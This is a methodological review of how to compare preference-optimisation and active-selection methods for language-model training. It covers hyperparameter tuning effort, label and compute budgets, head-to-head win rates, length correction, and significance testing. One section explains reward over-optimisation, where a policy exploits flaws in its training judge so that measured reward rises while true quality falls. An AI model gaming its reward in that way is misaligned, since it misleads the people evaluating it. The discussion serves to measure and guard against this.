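A setting may differ between experiments if it is the same within each comparison. Oh and colleagues allowed 512 tokens for their smaller models and 1,024 for Qwen2.5-7B, which they also trained at a fifth of the learning rate. Both selectors used the same settings for each model, so the comparison between selectors is fair, but differences between Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller models are harder to interpret.

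When the source of responses is fixed, researchers can give every selector identical responses and labels. Melikidze and colleagues did this by generating and scoring the whole pool before they tested any selector. This removed noise from both the responses and the labels, but it required far more generation and scoring than any single selector would need in practice. Online conditions can share responses only in the first round.

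### Plotting quality against labels and computation

A paper should plot quality against the number of labels and, separately, against total computation. The first plot shows how much each method learns from the judge's labels, and the second shows how much computation it needs to do so. Total computation should include generating candidates, scoring them, running the judge and training the policy. GPU-hours are a better unit than wall-clock time because they depend less on how many machines ran in parallel, but they still depend on the type of GPU.

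Recent papers report parts of this. Pukdee and colleagues come closest, since they plot accuracy against the number of pairs for each pool size and compare how much generation each needs to reach the same accuracy. Melikidze and colleagues plot quality against labels and list GPU-hours for each stage separately. Oh and colleagues report the time per cycle and final win rates. Asghari and colleagues plot win rate against labels but don't report computation.

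The second plot can change which points readers should compare. In the worked example where judging each label takes as much computation as two generations, active selection uses the equivalent of 90,000 generations to collect 5,000 labels. Random selection could collect 22,500 labels with the same computation, so on a plot against computation readers should compare those two points instead of comparing the methods at 5,000 labels each. If labels come from people, researchers can convert both axes into money and draw the curves at two or three label prices, so readers can find the price closest to their own.

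## How should hyperparameters be tuned and reported?

A comparison can be unfair if researchers tried more hyperparameter settings for one condition than for the other, even if both had the same label budget and used the same amount of computation per run. Hyperparameters include the KL weight $\beta$, the weight of any exploration bonus, and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights. Researchers usually train with several values and report the best result, so the condition with more tries tends to score higher even when the methods are equally good.

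### How extra tries create a gain

Suppose a method has five possible settings, which give win rates of 50%, 52%, 54%, 56% and 58%, and nobody knows beforehand which is which. A researcher who trains once with a randomly chosen setting gets 54.0% on average. A researcher who makes five independent random choices and keeps the best result gets 57.2% on average. If the baseline gets one try and the new method gets five, the new method appears to gain 3.2 points on average, even though the methods are identical. It scores higher than the baseline in 72% of such comparisons and lower in 8%.

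The general formula takes a few steps. Sort the win rates of the $n$ settings from lowest to highest, $v_1 \le v_2 \le \dots \le v_n$. A random try gives $v_j$ or less with probability $j/n$, so all $k$ tries do so with probability $(j/n)^k$. Subtracting the probability that they all give $v_{j-1}$ or less leaves the probability that the best is exactly $v_j$. The expected best of $k$ tries is therefore

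$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } k] = \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j \left[\left(\frac{j}{n}\right)^k - \left(\frac{j-1}{n}\right)^k\right].$$

In this example, the setting with 58% really is better than the one with 54%, and a test on new prompts would confirm it. The comparison is unfair because the baseline could have had the same improvement. Picking the best run also adds a gain from chance. If all five settings are equally good but measured win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the five will be about 1.7 points too high on average. That gain disappears when the researcher retrains with the chosen setting.

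### Results as a function of tuning effort

Giving both methods the same number of tries is fairer, but the winner can still depend on that number. In this invented example, method A has the five win rates above, and method B's settings give 54%, 55%, 55%, 56% and 56%.

| Tries | Expected best, method A | Expected best, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 55.2% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 56.4% | 55.8% |
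| 5 | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10 | 57.8% | 56.0% |

Developers should choose B if they can do only one run and A if they can do ten. Reporting only the best result of a large search would favor A in both cases. Researchers can draw these curves without more training because the formula needs only the results of the completed search. The estimates become less reliable as $k$ approaches the number of completed runs, since the curve cannot rise above the best result found.

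In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) criticised the common practice in preference optimisation of comparing the best version of a new method with a baseline at its default settings. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model, with DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised version of DPO across a wide range of settings, which took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

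At their best settings, the three methods performed similarly. DPO's responses beat SimPO's on 47.5% of prompts and lost on 51.1%. When Ahrabian and colleagues compared the runs at the 75th percentile of each method's results, DPO beat SimPO on only 44.3% of prompts. Many DPO runs had failed to improve on the starting model. SimPO was therefore the safer choice for someone who could do only a few tuning runs, even though its best result was barely better.

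The number of tries was also unequal in this study. SimPO has two settings of its own, which gave 24 combinations, while DPO had five values of $\beta$. This favours SimPO when best results are compared but matters much less at the 75th percentile. But percentiles depend on the range searched. Adding several bad values of $\beta$ to DPO's range would lower its 75th percentile without changing the method. A curve of expected results is therefore meaningful only alongside the search range.

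### Eight losses with one tuning procedure

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) tuned eight preference-optimisation losses in much the same way. Four, including DPO, are pairwise, meaning they train on the difference between the winner's and loser's scores. The other four are pointwise and push the winner's score up and the loser's score down separately.

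Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, originally combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and had no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave them a separate fine-tuning stage and added a $\beta$, so that all eight losses had the same hyperparameters to tune. Every run started from a fine-tuned model and trained for one pass over a fixed preference dataset. They planned to test at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each loss. The table shows the published search for the largest Llama model (eight billion parameters) and the resulting win rates on Arena-Hard.

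| Loss | Type | Values of $\beta$ | Learning rates | Combinations | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 6, from 0.001 to 0.1 | 3 | 18 | 19.0% |
| IPO | pairwise | 6, from 0.0007 to 0.1 | 3 | 18 | 19.1% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 7, from 0.05 to 5 | 1 | 7 | 21.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 6, from 0.05 to 2 | 4 | 24 | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 7, from 0.001 to 0.2 | 4 | 28 | 17.3% |
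| NCA | pointwise | 9, from 0.0001 to 0.05 | 4 | 36 | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 6, from 0.00005 to 0.003 | 4 | 24 | 15.2% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 6, from 0.05 to 2 | 4 | 24 | 13.5% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, the other losses do about as well as DPO or worse. SimPO and ORPO scored about two points higher than DPO here, but the confidence intervals (roughly ±2 points) overlap. The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses is clearer, with the pointwise losses doing worse. Unequal tuning can't explain this gap, because the pointwise losses had more tries on average. Averaging each loss's three best runs on AlpacaEval 2 separated the groups the same way, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

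On an easier task, summarising Reddit posts with a three-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%. The eighth, ASFT, reached 87.2% when $\beta$ was tuned. With $\beta$ fixed at one, which is equivalent to the original loss, it reached only 43.8% at the best learning rate for that value. Comparing tuned DPO against ASFT with $\beta$ fixed at one would have shown a 47-point lead for DPO, rather than the four-point lead found when both were tuned.

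The grid of learning rates may have been too narrow. With Mistral 7B, six of the eight losses did best at the lowest rate in the grid, and with the two Llama models trained on general instructions, DPO did best at the highest, so a wider search might find better values. Gorbatovski and colleagues also chose learning rates by win rate on AlpacaEval 2, one of the benchmarks they report, so the peak scores on that benchmark are probably a little too high.

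All of these runs were offline, and Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for online training. In online training, a bad setting also affects the data in later rounds, so differences between settings could grow.

### Tuning an online method uses labels

Offline training can reuse one set of labels for every hyperparameter setting, but an online method needs new labels for each one. Suppose an online method needs 20,000 labels per run to match an offline run with 200,000. If a developer tries five settings, the online method uses 100,000 labels and the saving falls from tenfold to twofold. With ten settings, the saving is gone. Labels from earlier runs could help train a reward model in later ones, which would recover part of the saving.

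Tuning with a simulated judge and then running once with people would avoid most of the human labeling that tuning requires. But Dubois and colleagues found that the suitable range of $\beta$ differed between simulated and human labels, so a setting chosen with the simulated judge might work poorly with people. An online method that works well at its default settings could therefore save more human labels than one that performs better when fully tuned.

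Short trial runs can also be misleading. When Asghari and colleagues ran online training without their affirmative nudge, lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse in performance, so the best learning rate depends on how long training lasts. A researcher who tuned on the first 5,000 labels might choose a high learning rate that would fail before 20,000. A paper that compares methods at several label budgets should either tune separately for each budget or state which budget the settings suit.

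That experiment is also a good example of how to tune an ablation. Removing the nudge while keeping every other setting would have shown only that those settings don't work without it. Asghari and colleagues also tested the two usual remedies, lowering the learning rate and going back to a policy saved before the collapse. Both versions finished below the one with the nudge, which is better evidence that the nudge itself helps.

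### How two online studies tuned their methods

Li and colleagues report the best result from five bonus weights for each version of GEB, their exploration bonus. They chose the weights so that the bonus was between $10^{-8}$ and 1 times the size of the main loss. They give a single learning rate for all methods and don't describe any search for f-DPO, the bonus-free baseline, or for the three earlier bonuses. They also don't give the value of $\beta$. Each version of GEB therefore had five tries, compared with apparently one for the baseline.

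This search favours GEB more than it appears to because it includes very small bonus weights. A tiny bonus leaves the loss almost unchanged, so a run with one is nearly another run of f-DPO. The best of five results that include such a run will seldom be much worse than the baseline, whether or not the bonus helps.

Repeated runs help estimate how much luck in choosing the bonus weight adds to GEB's scores. Under the KL penalty, f-DPO averaged 77.5% with Mistral and 72.9% with Llama over five runs, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.9 points. If these results are roughly normally distributed, the best of five f-DPO runs would average about 79.0% and 73.9%. Compared with those figures, the leads of the three GEB versions in the main results shrink from 1.3–2.6 points to 0.7–2.0 with Mistral, and from 1.2–1.9 to 0.5–1.1 with Llama. Luck therefore probably explains only part of the gain.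 However, these runs can't rule out that a search over $\beta$ or the learning rate would have improved f-DPO as well.

A stricter comparison would tune f-DPO's own settings over five tries. The three earlier bonuses should have the same search over bonus weights as GEB. Without it, their results in that paper are hard to interpret, because a bonus that is far too strong or too weak can look useless even if the idea is sound.

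Asghari and colleagues developed all four conditions by trial and error, changing both the algorithms and the hyperparameters, and state that they do not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. They describe in detail the networks that estimate uncertainty, including the width of each layer, but do not report the values of the learning rate, $\beta$ or the nudge, or how many versions they tried.

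Their choice of a final offline policy raises less doubt. They made it using the separate tuning prompts, which the paper calls a test set, so it doesn't inflate the reported results. But researchers often spend more time improving their own method than a baseline, and without a count of tries, readers can't tell whether that happened during the rest of development.

Uneven tuning can also distort estimates of how many labels a method saves. Suppose better settings would have raised a baseline's win rate from 70% to 73.2%, the same gap as between one try and five in the first example. On the earlier hypothetical curve for offline training, the untuned baseline would need about three times as many labels to reach 73.2%, so any rival's saving would look about three times too large.

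### Why shared settings can also be unfair

Using the same hyperparameters in both conditions seems to avoid the problem, but the best settings depend on the training data, and a new sampler changes the data. The DPO loss shows how this happens. At the start of training, the implicit rewards are all zero. If the true reward gap between two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ is $\Delta$, and the judge draws labels from the Bradley-Terry model, the average push on the policy from that pair is

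$$\beta\left(\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left[\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_2 \mid x)\right].$$

The factor in the first bracket is 0.05 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.45 for a gap of 3. Each label affects the update equally strongly in both cases, but labels on near-ties often conflict and cancel out, while labels on pairs with a wide gap nearly always agree, so their effects add up. A sampler that selects near-ties may therefore need larger batches or a lower learning rate to average out the noise. With a sampler that selects wide gaps, the same learning rate can move the policy much further in the same number of updates, perhaps past the point where it performs best. Common optimisers rescale the updates but don't remove this difference in consistency.

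The best $\beta$ can change for a similar reason. When labels always agree, DPO keeps widening the difference between the winner's and loser's log-ratios, and $\beta$ determines when this slows down. The pair's weight in the gradient falls to 0.05 when that difference reaches 30 if $\beta$ is 0.1, or 300 if $\beta$ is 0.01. On near-ties, contradictory labels limit the difference much earlier, so a small $\beta$ is less risky.

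Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best values can depend strongly on the data. With the same three-billion-parameter model, DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.05 on Reddit summaries and 0.01 on general instructions. For ASFT, the best $\beta$ was 200 times larger on general instructions than on Reddit summaries. Two samplers that use the same prompts and policy will usually produce data that differ less than these two datasets, so their best settings should be closer, but the DPO analysis suggests that they can still differ.

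The following invented win rates show how a shared setting can decide the result.

| | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.03$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 62% | 60% | 57% |
| Active selection | 57% | 61% | 63% |

If the researchers tune $\beta$ on random pairs and use that value for both conditions, random selection wins by five points. If they tune it on active selection instead, active selection wins by six. If they tune it separately for each condition, active selection wins by one.

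A shared setting can still provide good evidence if it favours the baseline. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested whether DPO improves when training leaves out the most difficult preference pairs. They tuned the learning rate for the baseline, which used the full dataset in random order, then kept it unchanged for the selected data, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.01 throughout. The selected data gave better results for four models on two datasets. With one of the models, they also tried higher and lower learning rates, and performance still dropped when training reached the difficult pairs. Worse results on the selected data would have been much harder to interpret, since a different learning rate might have reversed them.

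The same study also shows how a search can affect the final evaluation. Gao and colleagues decided to keep half of one dataset after looking at win rates on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. They then compared their method with others on the same benchmark, using a different judge. For several of the other methods, they took results from an earlier paper instead of tuning the methods again.

The main negative result on active selection comes from Oh and colleagues, who used the same settings for the active and random selectors. Their active selector, which selected for wide gaps in implicit reward, might have done better with its own learning rate or $\beta$. Its poor results are good evidence against substituting it for random selection without retuning, but weaker evidence that it could not beat random selection after tuning.

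The most informative design trains both conditions on the same grid, for example three learning rates combined with three values of $\beta$. Researchers can then use those eighteen runs to report the difference at each shared setting and the difference when each condition is tuned separately. If active selection wins at nearly every setting, the exact choice of settings hardly matters. If it wins only when the conditions are tuned separately, developers need to know that it requires tuning. Researchers should choose the best setting for each condition on a separate set of prompts, then retrain with new random seeds before the final evaluation.

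### What to report

Many papers leave out settings that readers need to repeat a run or judge whether a comparison was fair. For example, Li and colleagues describe replacing the reference policy after each round as optional in their algorithm, but their list of settings omits whether they did it. They report bonus weights of 50, 0.05 and 0.000005 for the three versions in their mathematics experiment. These weights mean little on their own because the three bonuses have very different scales, so the size of the bonus relative to the main loss is more useful to report.

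An online experiment should report the following for every condition, including the baselines.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| $\beta$ | its value in each round, with the range of the judge's rewards |
| Learning rate | its highest value, and how it changes during training |
| Batch size | preference pairs per update, added up over all GPUs |
| Updates per round | their number, and how often training reuses each label |
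| Number of rounds | how many there are, and how many labels each one adds |
| Reference resets | whether the reference policy in the loss changes, and when |
| Pool size | responses per prompt, and the rule for duplicates |
| Temperature | separate values for collecting labels and for evaluation, with any limit on which tokens the model can choose |
| Bonus weight | its value, its size relative to the main loss, and any change between rounds |
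| Uncertainty-model settings | the number and size of the networks, what they start from, and how they learn |
| Search ranges | every value tried, including values dropped early |
| Number of trials | all runs, including failed and abandoned ones, and the labels they used |
| Selection metric and data | the judge and prompts used to choose settings, and whether the final evaluation uses them too |
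| Checkpoint rule | how often training saves the policy, and how researchers choose the final version |

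## How should the outcome be measured, and how certain is it?

A well-tuned experiment can still rank two methods wrongly if its metric doesn't capture the difference between them, or if the difference is smaller than the noise. Most papers in this field report each method's win rate against the reference policy. Often the judge that supplied the training labels also decides the wins, and the win rate is averaged over about three runs.

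### Reference policy or head to head

Two methods can do equally well against the reference policy even when one usually beats the other. In an invented example, the reference policy's responses always have a reward of zero.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on 70% of prompts | 3 | 2 |
| Reward on the other 30% | -2 | -1 |
| Win rate against the reference policy | 70.3% | 69.7% |

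Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B in 59% of head-to-head comparisons. A's responses are better on most prompts, but a response with a reward of two wins 88% of comparisons with the reference policy, so increasing the reward to three adds little to the win rate. As policies improve, their win rates against the reference become even harder to tell apart. If one policy's reward is always four above the reference's and another's is always five above, their win rates are 98.2% and 99.3%, yet the better policy wins 73% of direct comparisons between the two.

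A claim that one method beats another needs a head-to-head comparison. The win rate against the reference policy still shows whether training improved the model at all, and it puts every method on one scale for plotting against the number of labels. Both measures can use the same saved responses, so adding the second requires only more judging. Six methods need six comparisons with the reference policy but form fifteen head-to-head pairs, so researchers can compare only the pairs their claims are about.

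### Why the training judge should not be the only evaluator

A policy trained on one judge's labels learns the judge's mistakes along with its preferences. If the same judge decides the win rate, those mistakes count as improvements.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. The starting model writes each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The answers' true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their training rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third answer gets the highest reward because it has a superficial feature that the reward favours. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks sound until training begins. This table applies the formula for the best KL-regularised policy to the example, with decreasing values of $\beta$.

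| $\beta$ | KL divergence from the starting model | Average training reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 3.90 | 0.640 | 0.401 |

The training reward increases with each row of the table, while true quality peaks and then falls far below its starting value, so anyone choosing a policy by training reward would pick the worst one.

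Shi and colleagues used the same reward model to label the responses and to calculate the win rates. They acknowledge that reward model scores are not enough, but they lacked the resources to add public benchmarks. Because their experiment treats the reward model's preferences as the truth, it is a fair test of how well a language model learns those preferences with each sampler, but much weaker evidence that people would like the resulting responses.

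A second evaluator should come from a different model family and have different training data, and human ratings of a few hundred responses would be better still. Language-model judges share some biases, such as biases towards long answers and lists. They are also biased towards their own outputs, although *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) found that this changed the ranking of models surprisingly little. If a gain appears only under the training judge, the policy has probably learned something specific to that judge.

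### Over-optimisation and reward-KL curves

Researchers call the pattern in the table reward over-optimisation. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured it by training small reward models on a large "gold" model's labels, optimising against the small ones, and tracking the gold reward. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that under reinforcement learning the gold reward followed

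$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve rises to a peak at $\log d = a/b - 1$ and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward.

A flawed reward does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the true reward makes every value wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so picking the highest-scoring response can't reduce quality. Researchers therefore have to measure the curve for their own judge and task.

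Collecting new labels during training reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward if $a$ and $b$ stayed the same throughout. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested such training over four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a seven-billion-parameter judge. In each round, the judge compared the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation tended to shrink over the rounds, but some remained after the fourth, however they combined the data and models from earlier rounds. An online method therefore needs an independent evaluator as much as an offline one does.

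The number of labels affects how far a policy can safely move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a law in which the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and the best gain followed the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely.

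If this law holds, going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels raises the achievable gain by only about 11% and the useful KL divergence by about 2.3. At the same KL divergence, a policy trained with 20,000 labels could be past its peak while one trained with 200,000 is still improving. Comparing each method at its own best point, chosen on separate prompts, avoids this problem. But the law may not hold for active selection, because the theory assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on information about rewards. The experiments also selected or reweighted the starting model's responses instead of training a policy.

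A reward-KL curve helps show whether a policy improved because of better data or longer training. Researchers can estimate the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. They then plot the independent evaluator's reward against this KL divergence for several saved versions of each policy. If the curve for active selection lies above the curve for random selection, active selection produced higher reward at the same KL divergence. If both methods lie on one curve and the active policy is further along it, random selection might reach the same reward with more updates or a smaller $\beta$.

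Shi and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence and report that their sampler balanced the two best, but the judge used in training also supplied the reward. Wolf and colleagues ran most of their methods with eight seeds and grouped the results by KL divergence. They plotted the mean and standard deviation of the judge's reward in each group, so the plot also shows how much the runs differed.

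Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement. The curves are therefore most useful for comparing two samplers trained with the same loss.

### Correcting for response length

Language-model judges tend to prefer longer responses, so a method can raise its win rate just by making the policy write more. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the responses. It then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predictions. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that this raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes from 0.93 to 0.98.

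As a simplified example, suppose a policy's fitted log-odds of winning are 0.1, plus 0.5 for every 100 words its response has beyond its opponent's. If it writes 100 words more than its opponent, it wins 65% of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 52%, so most of its apparent lead comes from length.

The correction can also remove a real advantage. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared both kinds of win rate with human preferences for three sets of GPT-4 responses.

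| Responses | Human judges | Language-model judge | Same judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced for quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected win rate was closer to human preferences every time, probably because the longer responses contained information that people wanted. These sets were chosen to differ in style, so the correction may work better for two ordinary training runs. Papers should report both win rates and the average response length. If the two win rates rank the methods differently, human ratings of pairs with similar lengths could help explain why.

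### What capability benchmarks add

Benchmarks with known answers can reveal damage that a preference judge misses. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, win rates rose while the models lost accuracy. Which method looks better can also depend on whether a paper reports win rates or benchmark accuracy. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness prompts, random selection consistently had higher win rates, while active selection had higher benchmark accuracy with every model.

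Benchmark accuracy can't replace the win rate, because a policy that didn't change during training would lose no accuracy. Plotting win rate against the change in accuracy, with one point per run, shows both the trade-off and any collapsed runs.

### Noise from the test prompts

A different set of test prompts would give a slightly different win rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger population. For wins and losses on $n$ prompts, the standard error of a win rate $p$ is then

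$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a win rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 prompts and a win rate of 55%, it is 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 58%. When the judge gives each prompt a probability instead of a win or a loss, this formula overstates the error, and researchers should use the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

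Testing both methods on the same prompts gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because some prompts are easy for both and others are hard for both. In this invented example, each of two policies is compared with the reference policy on the same 1,000 prompts.

| | B wins | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| **A wins** | 450 | 140 |
| **A loses** | 110 | 300 |

A's win rate is 59% and B's is 56%. Treating the two results as independent gives the three-point difference a standard error of 2.2 points. A paired test uses the difference on each prompt, which is zero for the 750 prompts where both policies had the same result. With the same data, pairing reduces the standard error to 1.6 points and narrows the 95% interval from 3 ± 4.3 points to 3 ± 3.1. With this much variation, detecting a true three-point difference 80% of the time would take about 2,200 prompts, and detecting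 a one-point difference would take about 20,000.

Sampling several responses to each prompt reduces the noise from the policy's own randomness. Researchers should average the scores for each prompt before calculating the standard error, because four responses to each of 1,000 prompts are not equivalent to 4,000 prompts. The standard error should also account for groups of related prompts. Miller found that ignoring such groups could make it three times too small. He also advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

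### Noise from training

More test prompts give a more precise comparison of two finished models, but training again with a new random seed would produce different models. A claim about methods needs repeated training runs. If $S$ is the number of runs per method, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations between runs, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the paired differences between prompts, the standard error of the difference is roughly

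$$\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{S} + \frac{\omega^2}{n}}.$$

Increasing $n$ shrinks only the second term. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of one point between runs, the error can't fall below 0.8 points, however many prompts the researchers use.

Recent studies suggest that training noise is often too large to ignore. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times with the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe and found that the variation between runs was about twice the error bar researchers usually quote.

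Fixing one source of randomness may not reduce the variation between runs much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models in each of three ways. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. In online preference learning, the sampled responses and often the labels are also random, and each affects the data in later rounds. Repeated runs should vary all of these sources of randomness.

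### Are the gains of Shi and colleagues larger than the noise?

With three runs per condition, a t-statistic divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{w}_1 - \bar{w}_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/3}}.$$

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equal. These figures use the published means and standard deviations with Welch's test, which allows the two conditions to have different variances.

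| Mixed sampler compared with | Gain, in points | Standard deviations | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-policy sampling, Safe-RLHF | 7.4 | 0.8 and 0.5 | 14 | 0.0005 |
| On-policy sampling, Safe-RLHF | 2.4 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.03 |
| Hybrid sampling, Safe-RLHF | 2.0 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.04 |
| On-policy sampling, Iterative-Prompt | 0.9 | 1.7 and 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The gain over reference-policy sampling is clearly larger than the noise between runs, but the 0.9-point gain is not. The two middle results are less certain than they look because a paper that makes several comparisons has several chances of a false positive. Holm's correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest of $m$ p-values by $m$, the next by $m - 1$ and so on, never letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. For the three Safe-RLHF comparisons, the adjusted values are about 0.001, 0.058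 and 0.058, so the two smaller gains just miss the usual threshold of 0.05. With only three runs, this result depends on the choice of test. A test that assumes equal noise in both conditions would put both gains comfortably below the threshold.

The standard deviations may also be too small. Shi and colleagues varied the seed only after the first of their three iterations, so the runs of each condition share their first iteration and any chance effects in it. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that its own runs also share a starting point, so their spread doesn't measure variation in the full training procedure. If the full standard deviation were 0.9 points in both conditions, the 2.0-point gain would no longer be significant, even before Holm's correction. The 7.4-point gain would remain significant unless the standard deviation exceeded about 3.3 points.

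These tests also treat the roughly 2,000 test prompts as fixed. If the prompt noise in the two conditions were independent, it would give the Safe-RLHF differences a standard error of about 1.3 points. The 7.4-point gain is far larger than that, but the 2.0-point gain isn't. A paired test would be more precise, but it requires the result for each prompt, not just the averages.

### How many runs are enough

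To detect a true difference $\delta$ with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, the number of runs needed for each condition is approximately

$$2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \frac{s^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\, \frac{s^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With a standard deviation of one point between runs, detecting a one-point difference requires about 16 runs per condition. Doubling the standard deviation raises this to 63. Three runs per condition are enough to reliably detect only differences of about three points or more, even when the standard deviation is one point.

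Running 32 online runs with 20,000 new labels each would take 640,000 labels. These would cost \$192,000 at the crowdworker price that Dubois and colleagues paid, or about \$3,800 with their simulated judge. Many researchers studying online methods therefore can't afford to test one-point gains with human labels, and they should report the smallest difference their experiment could have detected.

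Several datasets or models can together provide more evidence than any one of them if researchers choose the main comparison in advance. Looking for significant results one setting at a time is less reliable. With 27 independent settings and no true differences, there is a 75% chance that at least one comparison has a p-value below 0.05.

### Showing that two methods perform equally well

A non-significant difference may mean only that the experiment was too small. Oh and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between active and random selection in some settings. Random selection led in 17 of the 27 settings and active selection in 10. If each method were equally likely to lead in each setting, a gap at least as large in either direction would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. This result gives no sign that active selection helps, but it can't show that the two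 methods are equally good.

An equivalence test can provide evidence of equality. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference too small to matter in practice. They then run two one-sided tests to rule out that active selection is worse or better by more than the margin. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the methods are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

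The 90% interval for Shi and colleagues' 0.9-point gain runs from about -1.7 to 3.5 points. With an equivalence margin of two points, the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. For a single setting in Oh and colleagues' study, with the typical spread between runs, the interval extends about five points on either side of the measured difference, so equivalence could not be shown with any margin below five points.

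The equivalence margin should reflect how much extra time and effort the more complicated method takes. If active selection takes twenty times as long per cycle, a developer might decide that a gain of less than two points isn't worth the extra time. If the methods really are equal and the standard deviation between runs is one point, showing equivalence within two points would take about six runs per condition, and showing it within one point would take about 18.
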